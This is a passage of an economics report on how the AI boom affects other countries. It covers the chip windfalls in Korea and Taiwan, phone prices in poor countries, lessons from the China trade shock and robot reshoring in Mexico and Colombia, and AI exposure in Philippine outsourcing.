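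A boom in one export can hurt a country's other exporters by pushing up the currency, which economists call Dutch disease. The won has strengthened, and in February the central bank listed growing weakness outside the technology sector as a risk to growth. But by October other exports were growing faster too, so this damage had not appeared in the export figures.

Household spending is growing faster in Taiwan than in Korea, helped by wages, dividends and rising share prices, but only about a third as fast as Taiwan's economy. The Taiwan Institute of Economic Research, a think tank, found that the gains went mostly to AI-related suppliers (EconoTimes, *TIER Raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP Estimate to 12.34% on AI Demand*, 2026). Taipei Times (2025) described persistent weakness in the island's traditional industries. Economists at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, subtitled their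 2026 outlook "Strong but uneven growth" (Lin, Yueh and colleagues, *2026 Taiwan Economic Forecast*, 2025). They expected unemployment of only about 3.3 percent in 2026, so workers in the weaker industries can look for jobs in a strong labour market.

Foreign investors own a large part of TSMC and Samsung. National income excludes the dividends paid to these investors but includes their share of the profits the companies keep, so it overstates how much of the windfall belongs to Taiwanese and Koreans.

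### Dearer phones

The same companies make memory for AI servers and for phones, and AI buyers are willing to pay more. Phone makers have to match the higher price or accept less memory. In August 2026, Taiwan's statistics office blamed higher prices for technology products on component shortages during the AI boom, Focus Taiwan reported. In November, it again listed consumer electronics among the causes of rising consumer prices, according to EconoTimes.

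When memory prices rise, cheap phones go up by the largest percentage because memory is a larger share of their cost. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the memory costs 20 dollars in a 120-dollar phone and 60 dollars in a 1,000-dollar phone. If memory doubles in price and the maker passes on the whole increase, the price of the cheap phone rises 17 percent and that of the expensive one 6 percent. A buyer with 120 dollars may be unable to afford the extra 20.

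Higher phone prices matter most in poor countries, where most people who use AI do so on a phone. The models run in distant data centres, so an old phone with a browser is often good enough, and people who already own one can keep it for longer. The loss falls mainly on people who were about to buy their first smartphone. Free open-weight models do not help them if they have no device to use them on. Import bills also rise. A country that buys ten million phones a year at 30 dollars more each sends an extra 300 million dollars abroad, much of it to memory makers.

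Buyers in Taiwan and South Korea also pay more, but their countries sell the scarce components, while most poor countries only buy them. These higher prices are a cost of the AI boom that can fall on other countries even if no one there loses a job to AI and few people there use it.

### If AI investment falls

Korea's dependence on chips makes its growth less stable. When electronics and chips made up 7.5 percent of GDP, a 10 percent rise in their output added 0.75 points to growth. At 20.7 percent, the same rise adds about 2.1 points, and a 10 percent fall subtracts as much. 이 explains that this larger share is one reason the central bank raised its 2027 forecast so sharply.

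The Bank of Korea has estimated the effects of a downturn in which AI investment is delayed, finance tightens and China produces more memory, as 홍 (2026) reported in *한은 "반도체 복합 충격 와도 내년 3%대 성장·수출 1조달러"*. Memory prices would be 15 percent below the bank's main forecast in 2027 and 51 percent below it in 2028. South Korea's growth would slow to 3.4 percent instead of 4.1 percent in 2027, and to 2.1 percent instead of 3.0 percent in 2028, leaving the economy about 1.5 percent smaller than in the main forecast. Exports would still exceed a trillion dollars in 2027 but fall to about 900 billion in 2028.

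The effect would be larger than this suggests, because real growth leaves out most of the effect of falling prices, just as it left out most of the effect of rising ones. If memory prices halve while volumes and costs stay the same, chip companies lose more than half of their profits, and taxes, dividends and bonuses fall too. The central bank warns of a considerable effect on exports, the current account and company profits. Some of this has already happened on a small scale. Shin blamed part of the weakness in consumer spending in late 2026 on a sell-off in AI-related chip shares.

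The central bank sees several possible triggers for a crash. AI companies are building data centres for customers they do not yet have, and paying for some of them with complex debt that does not appear on their balance sheets. Some businesses are switching to cheaper AI to cut their bills. High memory prices have also drawn in Chinese manufacturers, which established producers would once have kept out by raising output and holding prices down. Taiwan's statistics office worries more about politics, and its list of risks includes wider American export controls and local opposition to data centres. It already forecasts that Taiwan's growth will halve in 2027, even without a crash.

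Phone buyers in poor countries would gain from the same fall in memory prices that hurt Korea.

Korea is saving much of its windfall abroad, which should soften a downturn. In September 2026 it had a current account surplus of 61 billion dollars and a net outflow of 54 billion dollars into foreign assets, according to central bank data in Xinhua's *S. Korea's current account surplus hits all-time high in September* (2026). Koreans could sell those assets to pay for imports if chip income fell. They would get less for any shares in American AI companies, which would probably fall along with memory prices.

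## The China trade shock in the United States

China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, and over the following years its factories took a large part of the American market for furniture, toys, clothing and many other goods. Economists call this the China trade shock. It is a natural comparison for AI because it is one of the best-studied cases of a country gaining overall while some of its workers lost a great deal.

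China had been opening its economy since the early 1990s. About 150 million people moved from the countryside to the cities, and factories gained access to foreign technology that the government had long banned. WTO membership then entitled Chinese exporters to the tariffs that members charge one another. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) puts American imports from China, in 2007 prices, at 26 billion dollars in 1991, 122 billion in 2000 and 330 billion in 2007, when American exports to China were only 57 billion. Over the same period, the share of working-age Americans with a manufacturing job fell from 12.6 to 8.4 percent.

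Most economists had expected little harm from Chinese imports. They reasoned that if furniture factories closed around Hickory, North Carolina, the workers would find other jobs there or move away, spreading the loss thinly over similar workers everywhere. A former furniture maker in Hickory would end up little worse off than a shop assistant in Houston. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) describes this as the prevailing view until research on local economies overturned it.

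### Measuring each area's exposure

The 2013 paper compares 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people live and work. Customs records list what the country imports, but they don't identify the places that compete with those imports. The authors therefore divide each industry's import growth among places according to where the industry's workers were at the start. For each of 397 manufacturing industries, they take the rise in imports from China and divide it by the number of Americans who worked in that industry. They multiply the result by the industry's share of local jobs, then add up the industries:

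exposure of area i = Σⱼ (Lᵢⱼ / Lᵢ) × (ΔMⱼ / Lⱼ)

Here Lᵢⱼ is the number of workers in area i and industry j, Lᵢ is the total number of workers in the area, Lⱼ is the total number of American workers in the industry, and ΔMⱼ is the rise in American imports of that industry's goods from China.

In an invented example, 100,000 Americans make furniture, and imports of Chinese furniture rise by $400 million, or $4,000 per furniture worker. Imports of medical devices don't change. Oakville and Millbrook have 10,000 workers each, including 3,000 in factories. All of Oakville's factory workers make furniture, so its exposure is 0.30 × $4,000, or $1,200 per worker. In Millbrook, 500 people make furniture and 2,500 make medical devices, so its exposure is 0.05 × $4,000, or $200 per worker. The towns depend equally on factories and differ only in what those factories make. The paper's main estimates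 rely on the same kind of comparison, because they control for manufacturing's share of local jobs to avoid attributing to Chinese imports a decline that was affecting all factory towns.

Imports from China can also rise because Americans want to buy more. In a housing boom, for example, people buy more furniture from both China and North Carolina, so imports and local jobs grow together and the harm from competition is hard to see. To correct for this, "The China Syndrome" uses China's sales to eight other rich countries: Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland. If Chinese furniture also sells much better in Germany and Japan, the likely reason is that Chinese factories have become cheaper or better. The paper counts only the part of each area's exposure to Chinese imports that those sales predict. It also uses each area's mix of industries from ten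 years earlier, in case firms had already cut jobs because they expected Chinese competition. This correction makes the estimated effect on manufacturing jobs about three and a half times as large.

The method would still give wrong estimates if all rich countries began wanting more of the same goods at the same time. To check, the study left out the industries where this seemed most likely. The estimated effect became somewhat larger without computers and slightly smaller without building materials. It also held up without clothing, footwear and textiles, which China dominates. The study found no consistent sign that the places later hit hardest by Chinese imports had already been losing factory jobs unusually fast in the 1970s and 1980s.

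### Effects on jobs and pay

A rise of 1,000 dollars in imports per worker over a decade reduced the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing by 0.6 percentage points. Oakville's imports per worker rose by 1,000 dollars more than Millbrook's, so if each town has 14,000 working-age adults, Oakville would lose about 83 more factory jobs.

Other local employers did not make up the difference. Total employment fell by 0.77 percentage points, and about three quarters of the people left without work had stopped looking for it. Roughly one in ten of those who lost a job went onto federal disability benefits. Weekly pay fell by about 0.8 percent on average. The fall came in services and other work outside manufacturing, where laid-off factory workers were competing for jobs and local businesses were losing customers. Factory pay did not fall measurably, perhaps because factories kept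 their most productive workers. Employment fell nearly three times as much among people without any college education as among people with some.

These effects lasted long after imports stopped surging. China supplied 23.4 percent of American manufactured imports in 2010 and 23.6 percent in 2018, but the 2021 paper still found lower employment and income in the hardest-hit areas in 2019. It estimates that competition from China caused 55 percent of the fall since the start of the century in the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing. Of that loss, 86 percent showed up as lower overall employment, so other sectors replaced few of the lost factory jobs.

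The damage was worst in areas with few college graduates and a narrow range of industries. "On the Persistence of the China Shock" (2021) suggests that growing industries needed graduates and that, once a town's main industry began to shrink, the decline led to further losses. It also cites research that found no detectable effect on local employment rates from a surge of Japanese imports between 1975 and 1985. Places that faced the earlier waves of Asian competition had higher incomes, more graduates and more patents than those that faced Chinese competition later.

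### Recovery without the displaced workers

In *Places versus people* (2025), Autor, Dorn and colleagues used employers' payroll records to follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019. Earlier studies counted the jobs in a place but could not show whether the same people held them. The table compares areas one standard deviation more exposed than average with areas of average exposure. A standard deviation measures how much places typically differ from the average.

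| Change since 2000 | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs, as % of the working-age population in 2000 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs, as % of the working-age population in 2000 | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs, as % of the working-age population in 2000 | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate, percentage points | −1.4 | about −1 |

By 2019, exposed areas had gained more jobs than other areas but still had a lower employment rate, because their population had grown faster than their jobs. The estimate of the 2019 gap in the employment rate is too imprecise to rule out zero.

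Few former factory workers took the new jobs. Moves from factories to other local employers explain less than 15 percent of the fall in manufacturing employment and less than 6 percent of the growth in other sectors. The new jobs went largely to people who had been under 18 in 2000 and to immigrants working in the United States for the first time. Women accounted for nearly three quarters of the net increase and college graduates for almost all of it. More than half of the new jobs were in health care and education, and many others were in shops and restaurants. The net growth was entirely in industries that pay less than average for similar workers.

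By 2010, the employment rate of people who had factory jobs in 2000 had fallen about one percentage point more in areas more exposed to Chinese imports than among similar workers in less exposed areas. The gap had mostly closed by 2019, but low- and middle-paid workers in the more exposed areas were still less likely to have moved up to well-paid work. The comparison drops people when they turn 65, so the 2019 figure leaves out everyone who was older than 45 in 2000.

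The displaced workers did not leave, although standard theory predicts that they would. They became less likely to take a job in another area, possibly because they had family ties, little money or cheap local housing, or because the places they might have moved to were also losing factories. Most of the long-run fall in manufacturing jobs came from factories hiring fewer young workers, especially white men without degrees.

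The 2021 paper finds that some immigrants and younger adults left the exposed areas, while the 2025 paper finds that the working-age population grew by 3 to 5 percent more there than elsewhere. The 2025 paper's main estimates account for fewer differences between areas, which may partly explain why these results differ. Both papers find a lower employment rate in the exposed areas.

### Counting jobs for the whole country

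The 2013 paper estimates that Chinese competition eliminated 1.53 million manufacturing jobs in the United States between 1990 and 2007, which accounts for 21 percent of the fall in manufacturing's share of the working-age population. The paper multiplies the local effect by the national rise in imports per worker, then counts only the 48 percent of the result that can be confidently attributed to supply from China. Without that last step, the estimate would be 3.2 million jobs, or 44 percent of the fall.

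Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014), in *Import Competition and the Great U.S. Employment Sag of the 2000s*, estimated a net loss of 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs of all kinds between 1999 and 2011. This wider count includes jobs lost at suppliers, which sell less when factories close, and at shops, where laid-off workers spend less. It also subtracts any jobs gained in other industries that hire the displaced workers. According to MIT's *Q&A* with Autor, about one million of the 2.4 million lost jobs were in manufacturing.

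Critics, including economists at the American Enterprise Institute, object to turning local comparisons into a national total. AEI's *You Autor Know* notes that the research mainly compares some areas with others. In the invented example, the method gives an 83-job gap between Oakville and Millbrook, but many pairs of results have that gap. Oakville might lose 100 jobs and Millbrook 17, for a total loss of 117, or Oakville might lose 33 while Millbrook gains 50, for a total gain of 17. Comparing the two towns would miss any benefit they shared, such as cheap Chinese parts that could help factories everywhere.

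The 2013 paper acknowledges this. It calls a national loss plausible because the United States imported far more from China than it exported there, so new export jobs were unlikely to make up for those lost to imports. Subtracting exports from imports made the estimated effect on manufacturing jobs about a quarter smaller. In a comment on the 2021 paper, Bertrand (2021) treated the shock's part in manufacturing's national decline as a separate question from the lasting damage to the worst-hit places.

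Critics also question the precision of the results. Towns with similar industries tend to have good and bad years together, so the 722 areas provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. The 2021 paper uses newer methods that account for this and reports that its main conclusions still hold.

Unlike local comparisons, models of the whole economy can estimate the national gain. They include the benefits of cheaper goods and let workers and firms respond to new prices. The 2021 paper cites several, including one that Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro published in 2019. Taken together, the models' estimates show a small gain for the United States from China's opening and possible losses in some regions.

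These models depend on assumptions about how easily people change jobs and places. In the model by Caliendo and his co-authors, workers can eventually move to regions where they are better off. The 2025 paper finds little sign that displaced workers did so, and favours models in which people move less and joblessness lasts longer. Using local estimates, the 2021 paper finds that incomes across the country diverged about four times as much as standard models predict. Even with generous estimates of how much consumers saved, many areas ended up poorer in absolute terms.

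The finding of a national gain is compatible with the local losses because cheaper goods could make the average American slightly better off while making Hickory worse off. Whether Hickory's workers shared in the gain depended on what the government did.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance

The United States already had a programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, for people who lose their jobs to foreign competition. Its payments rose sharply in percentage terms where imports rose, but they started very low and averaged only about 2 dollars per American in 2007.

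For each extra 1,000 dollars of Chinese imports per worker, annual payments under the programme rose by 23 cents per resident, according to the 2013 paper. Total government payments to individuals rose by 58 dollars per resident, including about 8 dollars in disability benefits and about 18 in medical programmes. The 23 cents works out at roughly 50 dollars a year for each job lost. The estimate is imprecise because the data on the programme cover whole states. Few people received anything, so those who did got much more than the average.

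Extra benefits replaced about a sixth of the lost wage income. Household wage income fell by 549 dollars a year per working-age adult, or about 350 dollars per resident, while benefits rose by 58 dollars per resident. Brookings' *On the persistence of the China shock* (2021), a summary of the research, reports that the programme helped some displaced workers but had a "vanishingly small" effect on average income in exposed areas. Hanson suggested putting more help into hard-hit places instead, such as larger unemployment payments, wage subsidies and local training.

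### How well the comparison fits AI

The China shock looks much like the loss of outsourced work if one thinks of Hickory as a small exporting country. Hickory sold furniture to people in Houston, who saved money by switching to a cheaper supplier. Hickory lost those sales, just as Manila loses sales when the bank in Ohio replaces its call agents with AI. But Hickory and Houston share a government, which taxed people in Houston and sent disability, pension and medical payments to Hickory under existing law. The Philippine government cannot tax the bank in Ohio to fund similar payments in Manila.

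Those federal payments may also help explain why jobs came back to the American towns. The 2025 paper suggests that factory workers who stayed and retired drew public pensions and health insurance, which paid for new jobs in local clinics and hospitals. The paper does not test this explanation. If it is right, a country that loses service exports lacks one of the things that helped towns like Hickory recover. But having its own currency gives the country an advantage that Hickory lacked. If the Philippines earns fewer dollars, its peso may fall, which would make its other exports cheaper and remittances worth more in pesos, but would also make imported fuel and food more expensive.

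The national gain does not carry over to the exporting country either. In the models, Americans gained slightly because the United States was buying the cheaper goods. When AI replaces outsourced call agents, the buyer of the cheaper service is in the United States, while the workers who lose their jobs are in the exporting country. The China shock is a closer comparison when the replaced agents work in the United States.

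Much of the money Americans stopped spending at their own factories went to Chinese workers, most of whom were far poorer than Americans. AI could instead move income from call center agents in Manila to buyers and AI suppliers in richer countries.

The effect of a shock also depends on the size of the country it hits. The 2013 paper cites a study by Liu and Trefler, who found that moving service work to China and India had barely affected American workers between 1996 and 2006. The same work could be a large part of the exporting country's economy, so if AI replaced it, India or the Philippines could lose far more than the United States did when the jobs moved abroad.

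American imports from China nearly tripled in the seven years after 2000, while OpenAI's revenue tripled in one year. The comparison suggests how quickly a software supplier can grow, since it has no factories to build in each industry and no goods to ship. It does not measure job losses, because most of OpenAI's sales probably replace no foreign worker. A client can switch to AI when its outsourcing contract ends, although connecting AI to the company's own systems takes time.

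American factories shrank partly by hiring fewer young people as older workers retired. A faster shock would leave less time for this, so companies would have to dismiss more staff. Call centres could shrink faster without layoffs because many of their agents leave each year. In either case hiring would probably fall first, and layoff counts would not include the people who were never hired.

In 2000, 78 percent of American manufacturing workers had no college degree and just over half were 40 or older. Call agents and programmers in Asia tend to be younger and better educated. In the United States, young people and graduates took most of the new jobs, which suggests that displaced office workers might adjust more easily than furniture makers did. But those graduates found work in growing fields where they did not compete with AI. Some also moved elsewhere in the country, whereas a graduate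 in Manila usually needs a visa to reach a better job market.

The jobs available nearby mattered a great deal in the United States, and they matter more where other work pays much less. Manila has a wider range of employers than Hickory, but smaller outsourcing cities may depend on a few firms, as American factory towns did. In Hickory, many people who lost their jobs stopped working, and some lived partly on disability payments. In a country with few such benefits, most displaced workers would have to take whatever work they could find, so unemployment might barely rise and the loss would appear mainly in lower pay.

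## Mexican export workers and automation abroad

Since 1965, American companies have been able to send parts to Mexican assembly plants called maquiladoras and bring back the finished goods, paying duty only on the value added in Mexico. In 2006 these plants produced 44 percent of Mexico's manufactured exports and sold 94 percent of their exports to the United States. Like the call centres of Manila, they sold labour to customers in one rich country who could replace it. After 2000, some of the plants' customers switched to cheaper suppliers and others to machines.

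### Chinese competition in the American market

Chinese factories could take American customers from Mexican exporters without selling anything in Mexico. By 2003 China had overtaken Mexico as the second-largest supplier of American imports, after Canada. Maquiladora employment grew by 10.6 percent a year in the 1990s but shrank by 1.2 percent a year from 2001 to 2006. *International Competition and Industrial Evolution* (Utar and Torres Ruiz, 2013) attributes close to half of this slowdown to China, though it calls the estimate crude. The American recession of 2001 also hurt the maquiladoras.

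The study uses a government survey of maquiladoras to compare industries in which China gained American customers quickly with those in which it gained them slowly. A rise of about 7 percentage points in China's share of the American market was associated with about a fifth fewer workers per plant, more plant closures and fewer openings. Philips, for example, moved an operation from Ciudad Juárez to China in 2002.

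The same rise in Chinese competition raised productivity by about 3 percent in the maquiladoras that survived, and these plants employed more technicians and administrators relative to production workers. The clothing industry shrank while industries that needed more skill grew. Part of the measured productivity gain may come from newer machines, because the survey leaves out equipment that the foreign parent company owns. The study follows plants rather than workers, so it cannot show whether someone who sewed clothes in a closed plant found work in a better one.

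### American robots and Mexican jobs

Robots let American companies bring some of this work back, which economists call reshoring. *Robots and Reshoring* (Faber 2020) estimates its effect on Mexico with the same kind of exposure measure as the China shock studies, but counts American robots instead of Chinese imports.

No records show which robots compete with workers in which Mexican towns, so Faber infers it from trade. Suppose American carmakers add 50,000 robots and imports from Mexico equal 4 percent of American car output. Faber then counts 4 percent of the robots, or 2,000, as competing with Mexican workers. Faber assigns a tenth of those, or 200, to a town that had a tenth of Mexico's maquiladora car workers in 1990. If the town has 100,000 workers, its exposure is 2 robots per thousand workers.

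American companies may have bought robots because Mexican workers were becoming scarce. To account for this, Faber predicts American robot use from robot use in nine European countries, the same kind of correction used in the China shock studies. Places that later had high exposure showed no unusual employment trend between 1970 and 1990, before industrial robots were common.

Each additional robot per thousand workers reduced the share of working-age people in private-sector jobs by 0.58 percentage points over a decade, compared with places without that exposure. For the average locality, the loss was 0.43 points between 1990 and 2015, or about 270,000 jobs across Mexico. The entire effect occurred after 2000, when American companies were adding robots much faster.

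Machine operators suffered most of the losses, an estimated 470,000 or so jobs. Men lost more than women, and people who had left school after the primary level lost the most. Other occupations made up for roughly 200,000 of the machine operators' losses, and some displaced workers seem to have found jobs in shops, other services and manual factory work.

The 270,000 jobs are a shortfall, not a count of layoffs. The employment rate in the average Mexican locality rose by 6.5 points over the 25 years and would have risen by about 7 without the robots. Exports per worker also grew, by about 8,200 dollars between 2004 and 2014, but American robots reduced that growth by about 1,600 dollars in the average locality. Faber notes that the estimate covers factories that left Mexico as well as those that never moved there. A count of companies bringing work home would miss the second group.

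Most of the jobs lost to American robots were in the United States. Faber's figures imply slightly more than one lost Mexican job per American robot, while an American study that he cites found about six lost jobs per robot in the places that installed them. Both estimates, like the local estimates of the China shock, leave out benefits that all places share.

Other research on Mexico is less pessimistic. Faber reports that a study using a different measure of exposure also found lower exports, and fewer factory jobs in places where robots could do much of the work, but no fall in total employment. Ripani reports in *The Future of Work in Latin America and the Caribbean* (Inter-American Development Bank) that American robots reduced employment in Colombia and Brazil while employment in Mexico rose.

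### Colombia

Colombia offers a cleaner test because local automation can explain very little of its job loss. It had only 124 industrial robots in 2016, and it sends about a third of its exports to the United States. In *U.S. Robots and their Impacts in the Tropics*, Kugler, Kugler and colleagues (2020) matched American robots to Colombian industries and places using social security records. They estimate that the roughly 70,000 robots added in the United States between 2011 and 2016 eliminated 63,000 to 100,000 formal jobs in Colombia. Employers dismissed more people and hired fewer. Women, older workers and employees of small and medium-sized firms were affected most, and job losses were greater in places that had exported more.

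These figures imply about one lost Colombian job per American robot, nearly the same as in Mexico. Mexico sells far more to the United States than Colombia does, so either the Colombian estimate is too high or the Mexican one is too low.

Newer results from three of the same researchers suggest that the Colombian figure is too high. Kugler, Kugler and Rodrigo (2025), in *US Robots and their Impacts in Developing Countries*, followed 2.9 million people who had formal jobs before 2010. Those in heavily exposed industries were employed for as long as others through 2016 but earned about 1.4 percent less in total. People who changed employers within their industry avoided the loss, while those who moved to another industry or another part of the country lost the most.

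The two studies also differ on who was hurt. In the newer one, losses were largest for high earners and employees of large companies. Older workers did badly in both. Part of the difference may come from which people each study covers, since a firm that stops hiring harms young people looking for a first job but not its existing staff. But this difference in coverage cannot explain why dismissals rose in one study and departures from jobs fell in the other.

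The 2025 results also show that Colombian exports fell mainly in the primary sector, which usually means farming and mining, so factory work returning to the United States is a poor explanation for the decline.

### Replacement and expansion

Robots in a rich country replace some of the work that a poorer supplier country used to sell to it. But they also make the finished product cheaper, so customers buy more of it and the manufacturer needs more of the parts and labour it still buys abroad.

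*Robots, Tasks, and Trade* (Bastos, Artuc and Rijkers, 2020) compares industries across rich countries over about two decades. It finds that robots raised imports by expanding production more than they reduced them by replacing foreign suppliers. When an industry used 10 percent more robots per hour worked, its imports from poorer countries rose by 6.1 percent, mostly in parts and components, and its exports to those countries rose by 11.8 percent. Producers in poorer countries thus sold more to the industries that adopted robots but also faced more competition from them.

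An invented example shows how the balance can tip. An American company sells 10,000 fans a week at 100 dollars, and each fan takes 4 hours of work in Mexico. The company installs robots in Ohio that take over one of those hours, then cuts its price to 80 dollars. Weekly hours of work in Mexico become

3 × 10,000 × (100/80)^ε.

Here ε is the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent.

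| Price elasticity | Fans sold per week | Hours of work in Mexico | Change from 40,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11,180 | 33,540 | −6,460 |
| 1 | 12,500 | 37,500 | −2,500 |
| 2 | 15,625 | 46,875 | +6,875 |

Mexico breaks even when sales rise by a third, which requires a demand elasticity of about 1.3. The rows differ only in how customers respond, with robots doing the same work in each.

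Expansion also requires the company to pass on its savings. If it cuts the price only to 95 dollars, Mexican hours fall to about 33,200 even with an elasticity of 2. If the robots take over all four hours, no increase in sales can bring the work back. The same arithmetic applies to a call centre when AI answers some of its calls.

Mexico's example also helps explain how the studies can disagree. Mexico specialised in assembly, which robots do well, while the imports that grew in the study by Bastos and colleagues were largely parts. Their study also measures the dollar value of imports, which can rise while the number of jobs falls. Faber adds that an earlier version of their study found no rise in imports from poorer countries for the United States alone.

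Bastos and colleagues also built a model of the world economy in which cheaper robots in rich countries tend to raise wages and living standards in poorer ones. But the model assumes that workers can move freely between industries, so it leaves out the transition cost. It describes where poorer countries might end up, while Faber's estimates cover part of the effects during the transition.

### Mexico's recovery

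Mexico regained its position in the American market. In 2023 the United States bought more goods from Mexico than from China for the first time in about twenty years. Demand for AI servers has since added to Mexico's exports, although the country keeps little of the servers' value.

The recovery came too late for many workers who lost their jobs. The number of export factories per million Mexicans was still falling in 2015, according to Faber's data. Someone who lost an assembly job at 35 in 2003 was 55 when Mexico overtook China again. In the American towns that lost factories to China, most of the new jobs went to other people. It is unclear from Mexico's export figures whether its displaced workers did any better.

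Mexico also had help that countries selling services may not get. From 2018 the United States put high tariffs on goods from China, Mexico's main rival. Call agents in Manila usually compete with American AI products, which the American government has little reason to make more expensive for American companies.

### Generative AI and traded services

Economists have begun to apply these ideas to office work. IESE Business School's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* (2026) describes a model by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamas in which the outcome depends on how capable AI is. If AI can do only routine work, it takes over that work in poorer countries, and the most knowledgeable workers there move to solving harder problems and might even export that service. If AI can solve hard problems, rich countries gain many more problem solvers and need more routine work, which poorer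 countries supply.

The hopeful result for advanced AI again comes from the expansion force, and it depends on people still doing the routine work. According to the article, autonomous AI may replace the least knowledgeable workers. A system that can solve hard problems can usually answer routine calls too, so poorer countries would gain only if using it for those calls cost more than paying people.

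*Automation without Borders* (Betai and Chen, 2026) is the closest study of what has happened so far. It uses records from an online marketplace where companies hire freelancers for tasks such as translation, writing and programming. About 91 percent of the transactions cross a border. Betai and Chen asked a GPT model 100 times to score how well AI could do the work in each of more than 2,700 skills, and averaged the scores. They then compared demand for high-scoring and low-scoring skills before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

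By the end of 2024, the number of contracts going to developing countries had fallen by 34 percent for a skill with average exposure, and their total value by 43 percent. One slide puts the fall in value at 53 percent, but 43 percent fits the study's estimates better. The study found no effect on contracts going to rich countries.

Freelancers who stayed on the platform won 37 percent fewer jobs each, but each job paid 41 percent more, so their earnings did not change measurably. The losses fell on people who stopped getting work. The share of jobs and earnings going to the top 1 percent of freelancers rose by 17 to 20 percentage points. Many freelancers learned new skills, but these were often close to their old ones and just as exposed to AI.

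The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. The 34 percent estimate is relative to a skill that AI cannot do at all, and some of the least exposed skills on the list involve defunct products such as Google Buzz, so demand for them is a poor guide to what demand would have been without AI. Some buyers may also have moved their spending from exposed skills to others, which would widen the measured gap without reducing the total amount of work.

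The fall took about two years, while American robots had no detectable effect on Mexican employment throughout the 1990s. Freelance work may be an extreme case, because a buyer can stop after any job, but a call centre's client usually has to wait for its contract to end.

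## Call centres and back offices in the Philippines

Philippine outsourcing companies do much of the same work as the freelancers who lost contracts after the release of ChatGPT, but they are still hiring. In 2025 they employed 1.89 million people and earned 40.3 billion dollars, according to *Industry Overview* (2026) by their trade association, the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines (IBPAP). That revenue equals roughly 8 percent of the country's GDP, but the industry contributes less than that to GDP because part of the revenue goes to suppliers.

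Only India has a larger outsourcing industry than the Philippines. North American clients provide 65 to 70 percent of the Philippine industry's business. By sector, financial companies provide just under a quarter. Outside firms do most of the work, while global capability centres, which multinationals own, bring in a little over a fifth of the revenue.

### What the agents do

Nearly nine in ten of the industry's workers, 1.68 million people, work in contact centres and related back offices. Some answer the phone, while others process insurance claims, assign billing codes to medical records, run payrolls or check social media posts. Paul Aquino, an agent in Davao City whom Guanzon (2026) interviewed for *AI makes BPO easier, but workers fear what comes next*, answers emails and chat messages about subscriptions, bills, accounts and technical faults.

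To settle a billing complaint, an agent has to understand the customer, look up the account, find the rule that applies, correct the bill or explain why it is right, and write a note for the record. AI can now do all of this for many routine requests if the client connects it to the billing system. Aquino uses AI to draft replies, summarise information and suggest solutions. He says its information is not always accurate and some problems still need a person.

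Back offices are also exposed to automation. AMRO, a research organisation that monitors East and Southeast Asian economies, says machines can now do data entry, customer support and parts of financial processing faster and more consistently. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* cites a Brookings Institution estimate that 86 percent of a customer service representative's tasks have high potential for automation. A 2025 International Monetary Fund study found that outsourcing had a higher proportion of jobs at risk of displacement than any other Philippine industry, according to Guanzon.

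### Growth since 2016

Despite this exposure, IBPAP's yearly totals have not yet fallen. The growth rates and revenue per worker in the table are calculated from IBPAP's figures.

| Year | Revenue, billion dollars | Workers, millions | Revenue growth | Workforce growth | Revenue per worker, dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 22.9 | 1.15 | | | 19,900 |
| 2017 | 23.4 | 1.17 | 2.2% | 1.7% | 20,000 |
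| 2018 | 24.8 | 1.23 | 6.0% | 5.1% | 20,200 |
| 2019 | 26.3 | 1.30 | 6.0% | 5.7% | 20,200 |
| 2020 | 26.5 | 1.32 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 20,100 |
| 2021 | 29.5 | 1.45 | 11.3% | 9.8% | 20,300 |
| 2022 | 32.5 | 1.57 | 10.2% | 8.3% | 20,700 |
| 2023 | 35.5 | 1.70 | 9.2% | 8.3% | 20,900 |
| 2024 | 38.0 | 1.82 | 7.0% | 7.1% | 20,900 |
| 2025 | 40.3 | 1.89 | 6.1% | 3.8% | 21,300 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 42.3 | 1.94 | 5.0% | 2.6% | 21,800 |

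The industry added 120,000 workers in 2024 and 70,000 in 2025, and it expects to add about 50,000 in 2026. Revenue growth has slowed less than hiring. In *The Philippine Paradox*, Ammachchi (2026) calls this growth without jobs, but that overstates the change because the workforce is still growing. Growth was also slower in 2017 and 2020 than in the 2026 forecast, so a weak year alone is not evidence of an effect from AI.

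Revenue per worker rose only 7 percent between 2016 and 2025, while American consumer prices rose by about a third, so revenue growing faster than the workforce is weak evidence that AI is making each agent more productive. If agents do resolve more contacts than they did in 2016, the Philippines has earned little from it, and clients have kept most of the gain by paying less per contact. The revenue per worker that stays in the Philippines could be lower still, because some of it may now pay for AI software that Philippine companies buy from abroad.

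### The lower targets for 2028

In July 2026 IBPAP cut its 2028 revenue target from 59 billion dollars to between 43.3 and 50.5 billion, and its employment target from 2.5 million workers to between 1.85 and 2.14 million, as Zapanta reported in *Philippine BPOs slash growth goals on AI shift*.

| 2028 target | Revenue, billion dollars | Workers, millions | Workforce growth needed per year from 2025 | Revenue per worker, dollars |
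|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, set in 2022 | 59.0 | 2.50 | 9.6% | 23,600 |
| Revised, best case | 50.5 | 2.14 | 4.0% | 23,600 |
| Revised, downside | 43.3 | 1.85 | −0.9% | 23,400 |

Revenue per worker is almost the same in all three targets. In the best case, IBPAP cut its revenue and workforce targets by the same proportion, so it is forecasting a smaller industry in which each worker brings in as much as it had planned. If it expected AI to let fewer workers do the same amount of work, it would have cut the workforce target by more than the revenue target.

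In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist JC Punongbayan describes the cut in the target as partly a correction of ambitious expectations, because the original required growth of 9.6 percent a year from 2025. When IBPAP set that target, reaching 2.5 million workers from the 2022 workforce required only about 8 percent a year. The industry kept almost exactly to that pace through 2024, but growth slowed in 2025 and left it about 90,000 workers behind.

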